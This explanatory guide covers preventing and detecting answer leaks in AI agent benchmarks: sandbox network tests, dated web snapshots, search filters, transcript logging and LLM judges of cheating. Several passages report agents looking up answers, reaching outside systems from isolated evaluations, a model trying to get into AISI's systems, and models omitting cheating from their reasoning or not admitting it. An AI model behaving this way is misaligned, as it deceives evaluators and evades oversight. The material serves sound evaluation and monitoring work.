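These results are better evidence of where agents look than of how often they mean to cheat. Gui's most serious category includes listing the installed libraries, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. The agents could only read the code, not change it, so they also had few other ways to make progress.

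Keeping the answer out of the agent's container is a simpler precaution that could have prevented CAISI's Cybench leak, in which a configuration file held the solution string. METR suggests putting reference solutions and hidden tests in a separate container with no network access. The harness can still read them for grading through a channel that the agent doesn't have.

Before a run, the evaluator can search each container for the answer to its task, such as the flag for a hacking challenge or an unusual line from the repaired code for a bug fix. The search will miss an answer that has been compressed or reworded. It can also raise false alarms, because some challenges deliberately put the flag in a file that the agent has to break into. A person therefore has to check each match.

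The task description needs the same review. Dan and colleagues classified 22 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as defective because the instructions revealed details of the solution or the tests.

### What benchmark authors can do

Many of these leaks originate in the benchmark, so its developers are often best placed to prevent them. The strongest protection is a private test set. Jain prefers tests built from code that was never public, and CAISI uses a version of CVE-Bench with some unpublished tasks. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for errors. CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset and withholding the rest.

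A gated download makes people request access or accept conditions before they get the files. That keeps out most automated collectors, but it fails if one user uploads an open copy, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. CAISI also suggests that authors release written solutions only on request rather than withhold them altogether, because its own system for reviewing transcripts became more reliable when it had the solutions.

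Benchmark authors can also put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. AI developers can then exclude files with that string from training data, and evaluators can filter out pages that contain it. This works only if copies keep the marker, and someone who pastes a single question into a forum will probably leave it out. Some authors encrypt the answers, but if the key is published, this prevents only accidental retrieval.

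### Checking the restrictions before a run

Hawk enforces its network rules but doesn't yet test them automatically. METR therefore tells evaluators to read the final settings before a sensitive run and confirm that they permit only the intended sites. Correct settings don't guarantee isolation, and in 2026 agents in several supposedly isolated evaluations reached outside systems. Evaluators should also test the restrictions directly by sending some requests that should fail and some that should succeed.

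Testing a network restriction needs both requests that should succeed and requests that should fail. Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates this by trying the same download in two containers, only one of which has permission to reach GitHub. The download works in the first and fails in the second, then works in the second once it has permission too. Without the successful downloads, a mistyped command or a broken connection could have explained the failure.

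The evaluator should make the requests from inside the agent's container, with the agent's tools and under the rules that apply while the agent works. The table shows invented results for a bug-fixing benchmark that allows a dated package mirror but not web search.

| Request | Should it work? | Did it work? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the model a short message | Yes | Yes | None |
| Run the project's existing tests | Yes | Yes | None |
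| Install a permitted package from the mirror | Yes | No | Add the missing package |
| Open an unrelated news site | No | No | None |
| Open the project's page on GitHub | No | No | None |
| Install the release that contains the fix | No | Yes | Correct the mirror's date |
| Use the provider's web search | No | Yes | Turn the tool off |
| Find the fix in the git history | No | No | None |
| Find the answer in the container's files | No | Yes | Remove the configuration file that holds it |

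Five of the nine requests behaved as intended. The missing package could have lowered scores, and the three leaks could have raised them. After correcting these problems, the evaluator should repeat all nine requests, because one change can undo another. For example, refreshing the mirror to add the missing package might also bring in newer releases.

Evaluators need to test the network requests only once for each configuration, but they have to check the files for every task. If a benchmark has 200 tasks and one task's container includes the answer, checking 10 containers at random has only a 5% chance of finding it.

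## Letting agents search the web as it stood on a past date

Forecasting and bug-fixing tests often use past events and bugs that have already been fixed, so today's web includes the outcomes and the fixes. Evaluators may still want the agent to search, because forecasters read the news and programmers read documentation.

A dated snapshot is a stored or filtered version of the web that contains only what was public before a chosen cutoff date. It lets an evaluator ask an old question and mark the answer at once. Forecasting evaluations can instead ask about events that have not yet been decided. The outcome then cannot leak, but the evaluator may wait months for a score, and models tested at different times get different questions.

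The right cutoff depends on when the answer became public. Britain's second quarter of 2026 ended on 30 June, but the statistics office published its first growth estimate on 13 August, so a snapshot from 1 July is safe for a question about that figure. A bug fix can become public before its release. In the earlier example, a package mirror that stops at 9 June 2021 excludes the fixed version of the library. If the maintainers had posted the repaired code for public comment on 3 June, a web snapshot from 9 June would contain it, and the evaluator would need a cutoff of 2 June.

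### Later pages, later edits and later rankings

The simplest leak is a page published after the cutoff. A search engine can filter out such pages only if it has the right date for each one, and often it has no date. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) examined the documents that four commercial search services returned for open forecasting questions. Only 36.8% of the documents had a date, and 6.7% of those were dated later than the day they were retrieved, typically because a page about an upcoming event carried the event's date.

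An old page can also change. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page of past share prices. The page's address and recorded date stay the same while its table gains new rows, so a date filter can let through the price the agent is supposed to predict.

Later events can also affect the order of search results, even if every page is old and unchanged. Suppose five companies each have a drug awaiting approval on 1 July, and the regulator approves one in August. Other sites then link to articles about that company. In October, a search for "drugs awaiting approval" may list the old articles about that company first, which gives the agent a hint even though no page states the outcome.

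### The Brier score

Much of the evidence on these leaks comes from forecasting tests, which usually use the Brier score. For each yes-or-no question, the forecaster gives a probability *p* that the answer is yes. The score for the question is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

Suppose an agent gives a 0.8 chance that a central bank will raise rates and a 0.3 chance that a rocket will launch by September. The bank raises rates, and the rocket does not launch by then. The agent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on the first question and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on the second, an average of 0.065. Answering 0.5 to both questions would score 0.25. An agent that had found both outcomes online might answer 0.99 and 0.01, and score 0.0001.

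Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 by answering 0.7, and a worse score of 0.25 by answering 0.9. A very low score over many uncertain questions therefore suggests that the forecaster had unusually good information.

### What date filters let through

Tao and colleagues tested the search services' own date filters on 60 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They reran searches they had first made while the questions were open, both with and without a filter for pages published before the forecast. A language model given the outcomes then checked the results for information from after the forecast date, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the filtered results.

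| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated, no filter | The same, with a date filter | Brier score with a date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results) | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, recorded while the questions were open | 10% | Not applicable | 0.224 (no filter) |

The 10% in the last row mostly measures the checker's errors, since those results predated the outcomes. The checker mostly flagged facts that were already public, such as a review score that had passed the threshold, or mistook an earlier game for the one in question. Exa's filter removed pages with later dates but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results.

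The forecasts improved far more than ordinary research could plausibly explain. Across all the settled questions, the last prediction-market prices collected before each event scored 0.176 (lower is better), and no model using Tavily's recorded results scored better than 0.208. Gemini scored 0.080 with Exa's filtered results.

Forecasting tests still use such filters. *TimeSeek* (2026), which compares ten models on 150 prediction markets, uses date-filtered search to keep out later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three protections: a language model that checks the search results for leaks, data tools that stop at the cutoff, and a block on sites that publish the outcomes. Even so, a second model found later information in 1.5% of the results that had passed.

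Leaving a margin between the latest allowed article date and the outcome also helps. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the checking instructions are to flag any article dated later than two days before a market closed, and any article with an earlier date that reports the result. The second case can happen when a late edition carries the previous day's date.

### An archive combined with screened pages

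FABench, a forecasting benchmark from October 2026, combines stored pages with filtered ones. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes its 287 yes-or-no questions, which are set at 1 July 2026 and have deadlines between two days and six months later. One asks whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter.

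Language-model agents wrote 254 of the questions, and the other 33 come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For scheduled announcements, a fixed rule sets the threshold from figures published before 1 July, so the outcome can't influence it. Other questions have less protection. In one round of writing, which covered sports, health and three other subjects, the agents searched the open web, and Wang, Wang and Deng acknowledge that some outcomes were visible. Limiting what the forecasting agent can read doesn't correct a question chosen or worded with hindsight.

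The stored part of the snapshot holds 20.1 million English news pages captured before 1 July by Common Crawl, an organization that collects copies of websites. It also holds 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last revision before that date. A copy captured in June can't contain news from July, even if the site later changes the page. The archive's search tool ranks pages by keyword, using statistics from the archive alone, so later events don't affect the order either.

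The archive lacks many company and government pages, so the search tool also queries Google with a date filter. Each page then goes through these steps before the agent can read it:

1. The software fetches the current page. It rejects pages from 14 prediction-market sites, whose prices the agent could copy.
2. If the page is a Wikipedia article, the software replaces it with the last revision before 1 July, which needs no further review.
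3. For any other page, the software strips out menus and advertisements and sends the text to a reviewer. This is a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, that receives the page and the cutoff date but neither the question nor its answer.
4. The reviewer removes leftover items, such as lists of recommended articles, so that a recent headline in a sidebar doesn't make an old article look new. It then decides whether the rest of the page was already online at the cutoff. If the timing is unclear, it can run two searches and read three pages, none of which reach the agent.
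5. If the text contains later information, or its timing remains unclear, the software withholds the whole page.

Withholding the whole page is safer than cutting only the paragraphs added after the cutoff date, because the surrounding text could still reveal what they said. The agent also never receives the search engine's titles and summaries, because the engine produces them today and they could contain later information. If the agent tries to open a withheld page, it gets the same error message as for a page that fails to load.

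### How many leaks the reviewer missed

In the runs that used only screened web pages, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages because they disclosed later information. That total counts a page once for each time a search returned it. The rate ranged from 13.1% to 20.5% across the forecasting models, which wrote their own queries.

To estimate how many leaks their review missed, Wang, Wang and Deng reviewed 3,087 pages twice, first at the low reasoning effort used in the benchmark and then at high effort. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of the pages. Fourteen pages (0.5%) passed the low-effort review but disclosed later information according to the high-effort review. This count excludes any leaks that both reviews missed.

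Even a rate this low can matter when an agent searches a lot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also took part as a forecaster, and its searches led to 71,452 reviews over 286 questions, or about 250 per question. At a rate of 14 in 3,087, about one of those 250 reviews would miss a leak. Claude Opus 5.5 searched less, with about 31 reviews per question, so it would encounter about one missed leak every seven questions. Many of these pages probably wouldn't help the agent, because the reviewer counts any later information as a leak, even if it is unrelated to the question. Evaluators should still estimate leaks per question as well as per page.

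### What searching added

Eight models answered the questions in four information settings. FABench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score. A higher index is better. A constant forecast of 0.5 gets 50 points, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The agent in the example with the central bank and the rocket would get 74.5. The table averages the eight models' results.

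| Setting | What the agent could search | Mean Brier Index | Mean gain from searching | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53.0 | – | – |
| Archive | Stored news and Wikipedia | 55.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 to 5.0 |
| Online-filtered | Screened web pages | 56.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 to 6.4 |
| Full | Both | 56.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 to 5.8 |

Searching helped every model in every setting. Searching the archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain seen in the full setting. Because the archive can't contain later pages, most of the benefit must have come from legitimate research. Models that read more pages tended to gain more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question in the full setting and gained only 2.4 points.

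All eight models scored higher with screened web pages than with the archive. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, the average lead was 0.9 points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8). Leaks that the screening missed could explain part of the lead, as could company and regulator pages, which the news archive lacks. The lead was largest in technology, health and culture, where such pages often contain the information that decides the answer.

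Wang, Wang and Deng conclude that the effect of leaks is no larger than this small lead. It could be larger, though, because the archive may contain useful pages that the web search missed, and leaks could have made up for those missing pages.

The agents' mistakes also suggest that few outcomes leaked. One question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The published forecasts were all too high, and the models gave probabilities between 0.72 and 0.99 in every setting. The film earned $43.1 million, which they could have learned from any later report.

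Legitimate searching could also correct a forecast. Without search, the models put the probability that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July at 0.60 to 0.83. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split in an earlier vote and that inflation was rising, and none put the probability above 0.30. The bank raised the rate. Across the benchmark, searching moved the models' average score from worse than a constant 0.5 forecast to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. The average stayed worse on another 76.

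Results from an earlier date were less consistent. On 232 questions set at 1 March 2026, with at most 20 tool calls each, searching the archive lowered the scores of two of the three models tested.

### Filters that know the answer

Agentic Time Machine also filters the live web, but its filter receives the correct answer. One language model checks search results and another checks the pages the agent opens. They remove anything dated after the cutoff and anything that states or strongly implies the answer.

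Chai and colleagues ran five models on 61 past questions with and without the filter, and scores were 25 to 37 points lower out of 100 with it. In one question, GPT-5.4 had to predict Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026. With the open web, it gave the exact figure of $249.41 in all three runs. With the filter, its three answers were $1.49 to $2.99 too high.

The researchers also checked the filter's decisions on 150 search results and 150 opened pages, which they labelled without knowing those decisions. The filter missed 2 of the 26 leaks among the search results and removed 4 of the 124 safe results. Among the opened pages, it caught all 41 leaks but blocked 14 of the 109 safe pages.

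The filter once blocked a *Variety* article that correctly predicted a Best Picture nomination for the film *Bugonia*. Chai and colleagues accept such mistakes because an agent can usually find similar background elsewhere but has no reason to keep forecasting once it finds the answer.

Wang, Wang and Deng object that the agent's evidence then depends on the outcome. Suppose six articles predict that a film will be nominated and four predict that it won't. If the film is nominated and the filter blocks three of the six correct predictions, the agent finds three articles predicting a nomination and four predicting none. If the film had not been nominated, the filter would have blocked some of the other four. In both cases, the filter skews the evidence away from the truth and can make the agent look like a worse forecaster than it is.

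Blocking pages can also reveal the answer. When Agentic Time Machine blocks a page the agent has opened, the agent receives a message that access is restricted. If the system blocks articles predicting a nomination but not articles predicting the opposite, the agent could work out which prediction was right. FABench's reviewer isn't given the answer, so its decisions can't reveal it.

A filter that knows the answer is better at recognizing a leak on an undated page. But Agentic Time Machine lets other undated pages through, and one misled an agent that had to predict the closing value of Japan's Nikkei share index. The agent submitted the figure from a LinkedIn post about another day. FABench withholds pages whose timing its reviewer can't establish, which prevents some such errors but also removes legitimate pages.

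Chai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between 11 filtered scores and the same systems' scores on live questions. But the 11 scores come from only five forecasting systems, and repeated runs of the same system are compared with a single live score. The correlation is therefore weaker than it appears as evidence that filtered tests predict live performance.

### Testing a snapshot

Cole and colleagues describe several tests of the web snapshot they use for OWE-Bench, their set of engineering tasks. The snapshot's page tool returns stored text from the cutoff date or earlier, and never loads the live page if no stored copy exists.

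One test looked for 1,100 objects created after their cutoff dates, and the snapshot service returned none of them. The true leak rate may still be above zero. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent tries, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is approximately 3/*n*, which here is about 0.3%. The test also doesn't detect later edits to old pages, because it only looks for new objects.

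A separate audit of search results found that 3 of 300 sessions searching for research papers, and 1 of 300 searching for code libraries, returned content that was newer than the cutoff or impossible to date. At the higher rate, an evaluator running 500 sessions could expect about five like these, though some might involve only harmless undated pages.

The researchers also used forecasting to check for leaks of later information. A model predicted the outcomes of 150 resolved Polymarket questions using search results from the snapshot, and its Brier score matched that of the market's prices at the cutoff dates. When the search results were filtered only by publication date, the model's Brier score was 0.052 better than the market's.

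A market price reflects the knowledge of many traders with money at stake, so a forecaster rarely gains a large advantage from public information alone. A model that matches the market may have just read the same news as the traders. If it beats the market by a wide margin only when it searches with a date filter instead of the snapshot, it most likely found information published after the cutoff date.

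To illustrate the size of a 0.052 gap, suppose the market's Brier score was 0.18 (an invented figure), and the model matched the market on questions without a leak and scored a perfect 0 on those with one. Beating the market by 0.052 would then require leaks on 0.052 / 0.18 = 29% of the questions, or about 43 of the 150.

Matching the market doesn't prove that a snapshot is free of leaks, because a model might do worse than the market without them. Every model in ForecastGym's recorded results did worse than the market. A model that would score 0.20 without leaks could match a market score of 0.18 if leaks gave it perfect answers on 10% of the questions. Cole and colleagues' content audit found a rate of suspect sessions much lower than 10%, but it covered research papers and code libraries, and forecasting relies more on news.

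### Old pages in today's order

BTF-2, another forecasting benchmark, uses pages that its developers collected while each question was still open, which keeps out later pages and edits. However, according to Wang, Wang and Deng, its search tool, RetroSearch, gets its ranking from a live Google search and then drops the pages that aren't in the collection. Pages that later events made prominent can therefore rank higher, a possible leak that BTF-2's developers acknowledge. The same query can also return different results from one run to the next.

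FABench's archive avoids this problem, but its web search does not, because Google's current ranking determines which pages go to the reviewer. The reviewer can withhold a page based on its content but can't tell whether the page would have ranked as highly on 1 July.

OWE-Bench's snapshot has a similar bias. In a comparison of matched pairs, it slightly favored research papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does. An agent looking for an engineering method might therefore find the one that later proved successful more easily than an engineer could have at the time.

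Tao and colleagues avoid the bias by saving search results every two days while the questions are open, which preserves the original selection of pages as well as their text. But agents tested later can read only what those searches returned, so the method doesn't test how well they choose their own queries.

### What the model remembers

A snapshot controls what an agent can find, but the model may have already learned the outcome in training. FABench's questions start on 1 July 2026 because Wang, Wang and Deng wanted a date after every tested model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Some developers don't publish their models' cutoffs, so the researchers had to estimate them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that even a published cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model knows nothing about later events.

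Scores without search provide a rough check on whether models already knew the outcomes. The best model in FABench scored 55.0 without search. Always answering 0.62, the share of answers that were yes, would have scored 51.5. The model did only slightly better, so it is unlikely to have known many of the outcomes. It could still have remembered a few, because knowing 5 of the 287 for certain would have raised its score by only about 0.4 points.

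These questions will not be a fair forecasting test for models trained on data from after 1 July 2026. FABench can generate new questions for any past date that its news archive covers, but BTF-2's developers have to plan each new set in advance because they must collect the pages before the outcomes are public.

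## Recording tool use and finding leaks in the record

Network rules, search filters and snapshots all let some leaks through, so evaluators also check what the agents read during their runs, which they can do only if the harness saved it. SWE-bench's repository, for example, hosts the logs of runs submitted to its public leaderboard. CAISI notes that after users discovered that agents could find later fixes in the git history, they went back through those logs to assess how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard. Evaluators can't know in advance which loopholes they'll need to look for, so they should log more than their current detectors use.

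### What to log

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Search queries | Whether the agent searched for the subject or for the benchmark |
| Addresses and excerpts from each search | Whether the results already showed an answer, even if the agent opened no page |
| Text of each page the agent opened | Whether the page contained the test question, its answer or both |
| Commands and their output | Whether the agent read a file or downloaded a page without using its search tool |
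| Installed packages, with version numbers | Whether an installation brought in a later fix |
| Harness configuration | Which model version, prompt, tools, limits and network rules applied |
| Network log | Which sites the container contacted, including any that the transcript omits |

Some browsing tools summarize a page before the agent sees it. The evaluator should log both the page and the summary, because the summary may omit the wording that identifies a copied test question, and the page alone doesn't show whether the answer reached the agent.

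Page addresses alone are a poor record, because a page may change before a reviewer opens it. Some commercial research agents provide little more. Wang and colleagues received only final answers, summaries and lists of visited addresses from three of them, so they matched the pages to the test questions and checked the matches by hand. Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and an agent from StepFun had done so for 9. The lists didn't show what either agent had read in its search results.

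The record can also show that a run was not a real attempt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges from Cybench under three prompts. Under one of the prompts, xAI's Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 runs within six messages, and in 13 it never used a tool. Judged by scores alone, it would have looked like a weak model that didn't cheat. The researchers excluded all 23 runs.

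Logs can also reveal broken tools. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a small program that searches tool outputs for the error "command not found" and lists the message, the command and the tool. If many runs contain the same error, the environment probably lacks software that the agents needed.

### A network log outside the container

The transcript shows what passed between the model and its tools, but it may omit some of what the tools did. If an agent runs a script that downloads a page and prints one line from it, the transcript contains the script and the line but may not contain the rest of the page. A network log records that the container contacted the site, and when.

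The evaluator should keep this log outside the container, because an agent that controls the container could alter or delete a log stored there. Even an intact log inside the container can miss part of what an agent does. When a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from an external service, its container's log could have shown the connection to that service but not what the code did next. The security alert about the attempt came from AISI's own systems.

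Network logs have gaps as well. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the log usually lists the sites and the amount of data but not the pages, unless a proxy decrypts the traffic. Searches that the model's provider runs on its own servers don't appear at all. The reviewer therefore needs both the transcript and the network log, with timestamps to match events between them.

### Matching addresses

The simplest detector compares each address in the search results with a list of suspicious sites and words. Han and colleagues looked for Hugging Face addresses. Wang and colleagues used a longer list with GitHub, flashcard sites, exam-preparation sites, the names of the benchmarks, and general words such as "quiz", "question" and "test".

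Address matching takes almost no effort, but many of the matches are harmless. On MedQA, addresses matched for 401 of the 1,273 questions, and the researchers' more careful detector found a leaked answer for only 34 of those, or 8%. The share was 33% on MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, and 2% on the newer MedXpertQA. The general words probably caused some false alarms, since a hospital's page about blood tests could match.

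Address matching also misses any site that isn't on its list, just as a blocklist does. It is useful for deciding which runs to examine first, but the number of matches is not an estimate of the number of leaks.

Kouremetis and colleagues apply the same idea to queries. Their program flags a search that names a hacking competition or contains a word such as "writeup". A query can show what the agent was looking for even if the search returned nothing useful, so this check finds failed attempts as well as leaks.

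### Measuring shared text

A more informative check compares the text that the agent retrieved with the test question. Wang and colleagues find the longest stretch of text that appears in both and divide its length by the length of the question:

overlap = length of the longest shared stretch / length of the question.

Suppose the question about the beekeeper is 320 characters long. A student forum that reprints all but the last sentence shares a stretch of 288 characters with it, so the overlap is 0.9. A textbook page that happens to contain the phrase "two weeks after a course of antibiotics" shares 39 characters, for an overlap of 0.12. The evaluator sets a threshold between the two and examines the pages above it.

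A small edit can sharply lower this measure. If a website changes one word in the middle of a 60-word question, the longest shared stretch falls to about half the question, even though the page still contains the other 59 words. Counting short sequences of words avoids this problem. The question contains 53 overlapping eight-word sequences, and the edit breaks only 8 of them, so 45, or 85%, still match.

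*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for each of 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. It counted a question as contaminated if the top five search excerpts contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The excerpts contained the answer for 25.3% of the questions, but only 13.8% met both conditions. Both conditions matter because short answers often appear on pages unrelated to the test. The study searched for the questions directly, so its figures show what was easy to find rather than what an agent read.

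An evaluator can also compare retrieved text with the reference solution. *Agent2World* (2025), a paper on AI systems that write small simulated worlds in code, checked every page and excerpt its search agent retrieved for any run of ten words or symbols that also appeared in the solution. There were no matches in 32 tasks from one benchmark or 18 from another. This check would catch copied code but could miss code with different variable names or an explanation of the solution in plain English.

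### Asking a language model to judge

Text overlap shows that a page contains the question but not whether it gives the answer. To find out, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the question, the correct answer and the retrieved text. They told it to report a leak only if the text repeated long passages of the question word for word and paired them with the correct answer. A practice question about a patient of a different age didn't count, nor did a medical guideline from which the agent could work out the answer.

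These instructions also don't cover a forum post that retells the beekeeper's case in other words and names the diagnosis, although such a post could help the agent as much as an exact copy. The detector's accuracy figures therefore apply only to close copies.

Judging costs more than matching text. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on their judge, compared with $384 on running their main agent. An evaluator can spend less by sending the judge only the pages a cheaper detector has flagged, but then the judge can't catch anything the detector missed.

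### How few cases the accuracy figures rest on

Wang and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human labels on Medbullets, a set of practice questions for US medical licensing exams. They report 100% precision, meaning that all of the judge's flags were correct, and 83.3% recall, meaning that it flagged 83.3% of the real leaks.

These percentages are based on very few leaks. The human labels cover the first 160 questions, and the judge flagged only 10 steps across all 298. A recall of 83.3% is five sixths, so the labels must have included either 6 leaks, of which the judge found 5, or 12, of which it found 10. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 36% to almost 100% in the first case and 52% to 98% in the second. The perfect precision also comes from only 5 or 10 flags.

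On MedQA, people checked only the steps that the judge had flagged, so the check can't estimate recall. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 94.85%, which is consistent with 37 correct flags out of 39, with an interval of 83% to 99%.

Precision also depends on how common leaks are. Suppose a detector flags five sixths of runs with leaks and wrongly flags 0.3% of the others. In 1,000 runs with 60 leaks, it finds 50 and raises about 3 false alarms, so its precision is 94%. In 1,000 runs with 6 leaks, it finds 5 and still raises about 3 false alarms, so its precision drops to 63%. An evaluator who moves the detector to a benchmark with fewer leaks should expect a larger share of its flags to be wrong.

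### How CAISI reviews whole transcripts

A judge that sees only retrieved pages can't detect an answer that the agent read from a file or obtained by installing a package. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that reviews the whole transcript. Three language models review each run separately. Each receives:

- a list of the known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, plus an "other" category
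- the full transcript, including tool calls and their results
- the run's score and the intended solution, such as the official bug fix or a walkthrough of a hacking challenge.

For each problem it finds, a reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also flag that the agent solved the task in an unintended way. The system then combines the reviewers' scores, and CAISI's published results include cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

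CAISI added some of this information after early versions made mistakes. The reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score. Giving them the intended solution reduced false alarms, particularly on hacking challenges, where competition organizers hide flags in many ways. A reviewer that knows the solution can recognize an odd-looking step as part of it.

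During development, CAISI preferred reviewers that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see a case the reviewers had missed. Some early versions flagged every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People read the flagged passages and refined the reviewers' instructions. CAISI also looked for runs on which the reviewers disagreed, since these often revealed an unclear rule. It saved the human labels to test later versions.

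Averaging protects against one careless reviewer, but it can hide a correct finding. A run with confidence scores of 8, 6 and 2 averages 5.3 and counts as a leak. A run with scores of 9, 2 and 2 averages 4.3 and doesn't count, even if the first reviewer found a leak deep in the transcript that the others overlooked. An evaluator who uses an average should also have a person read any run with one very high score.

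Long transcripts make such misses more likely. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge and found that it often missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their runs averaged 111 messages. They therefore added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious queries and commands. If the program found something the judge had not flagged, the judge reviewed that passage again, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

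The program was deliberately overinclusive. In a hacking challenge, a command that reads a secret file may be a legitimate part of the attack on the target server or may be aimed at the agent's own environment. The program flagged both, and the judge used context to tell them apart. However, if neither the program nor the judge found anything, the system accepted the run as clean. The researchers had not tested the judge separately on labelled runs before the study, so its overall recall is unknown.

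The choice of judge matters too. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which checks whether models' reasoning supports their answers, tried three judges. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to return its verdict in the required format, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsatisfactory results even after many revisions of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best, and the researchers used it for every model they tested so that differences between judges wouldn't look like differences between models.

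To check a judge properly, evaluators need runs that people have already labelled. METR (2025) began using language models to monitor its evaluations before it had such a set, then built one called MALT. It contains runs in which agents behaved in ways that threaten an evaluation, sometimes because they were instructed to, and many harmless runs, which are essential for measuring false alarms.

### What models report about themselves

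Asking an agent whether it broke the rules would take less work than reviewing its transcript. AISI tested asking agents in its cyber evaluations. A language model first reviewed the runs and marked the runs and actions in which an agent had attempted to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, and its staff read transcripts before it publishes capability results.

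When AISI asked the models about their actions, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. An evaluator who relied on the models' answers would therefore miss many of the cases that the monitor found.

The models' visible reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, a news article on the study, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classified as cheating, because it decides for each action whether to write any. The article also reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

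A detector that read only the reasoning could also distort comparisons between models. AISI's monitor found attempts in 9.1% of Opus 4.7's runs and 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the shares of actions with visible reasoning also applied to runs, such a detector would find attempts in at most about 1.2% of Opus 4.7's runs and 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol would then appear to cheat six times as often as Opus 4.7, although the rate the monitor found was less than one and a half times as high.

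Kouremetis and colleagues found a similar pattern. Models still tried to cheat in 43 runs under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean failure. The researchers found only seven instances of a model mentioning the rule before breaking it.

An admission is still useful because it can lead a reviewer to the right passage, and the reasoning sometimes shows how the model understood the task. But if a model doesn't mention a forbidden action, that is little evidence that it didn't take one.

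### From flags to an estimate

An evaluator who knows a detector's precision and recall can estimate the true number of leaks. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 1,000 runs. If its precision is 95%, 57 of those flags are real leaks. If its recall is 83.3%, meaning it catches that share of all leaks, the total is 57 / 0.833, or about 68, so the detector missed about 11.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the recall figure. If the recall came from 5 successes in 6 cases, its interval runs from 36% to almost 100%, so the total could be anywhere from 57 to about 159. Better labels from another benchmark may not help much, because the detector may miss different things there.

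A more dependable method is to read a random sample of the runs that the detector did not flag. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of the 940 unflagged runs and finds 3 leaks, or 1%. That suggests about 9 leaks among the 940 and 66 in total, which puts the detector's recall at about 86%.

If the reviewer finds no leaks in the 300 runs, the detector may still have missed some. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for snapshots, the rate of missed leaks could be as high as about 1%, or about 9 of the 940 runs, so the plausible range for the total is 57 to 66. If the reviewer also overlooks one leak in five, the limit rises to 1.25%, or about 12 runs.

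With fewer runs, finding no leaks is consistent with a much higher true leak rate. *Agent2World* reports no copied code in checks of 32 and 18 tasks, so by the same rule the true rates could be as high as about 9% and 17%.

The rule also applies only to independent runs. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks give 300 runs, but if one task has a walkthrough online, the agent may find it in all ten attempts. These runs therefore provide less information about how many tasks have leaks than one run on each of 300 tasks would. An evaluator with time to read 300 runs should spread them over as many tasks as possible.

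Finding no leaks on one set of questions doesn't rule them out on another either. Wang and colleagues found none when they tested Valyu, a commercial research agent, on 100 MedQA questions. Valyu's search draws partly on PubMed, a database of medical research, so they also tested it on 100 questions written from PubMed abstracts. Most of those had leaks, though the paper gives the figure as 78% in one place and 65% in another.

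### How common leaks are

Published rates range from 0.1% to 37.1%, but much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* gives the lowest, which are CAISI's rates of successful lookups, as 0.3% for Cybench (four runs) and 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified (two runs). People confirmed every case, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others.

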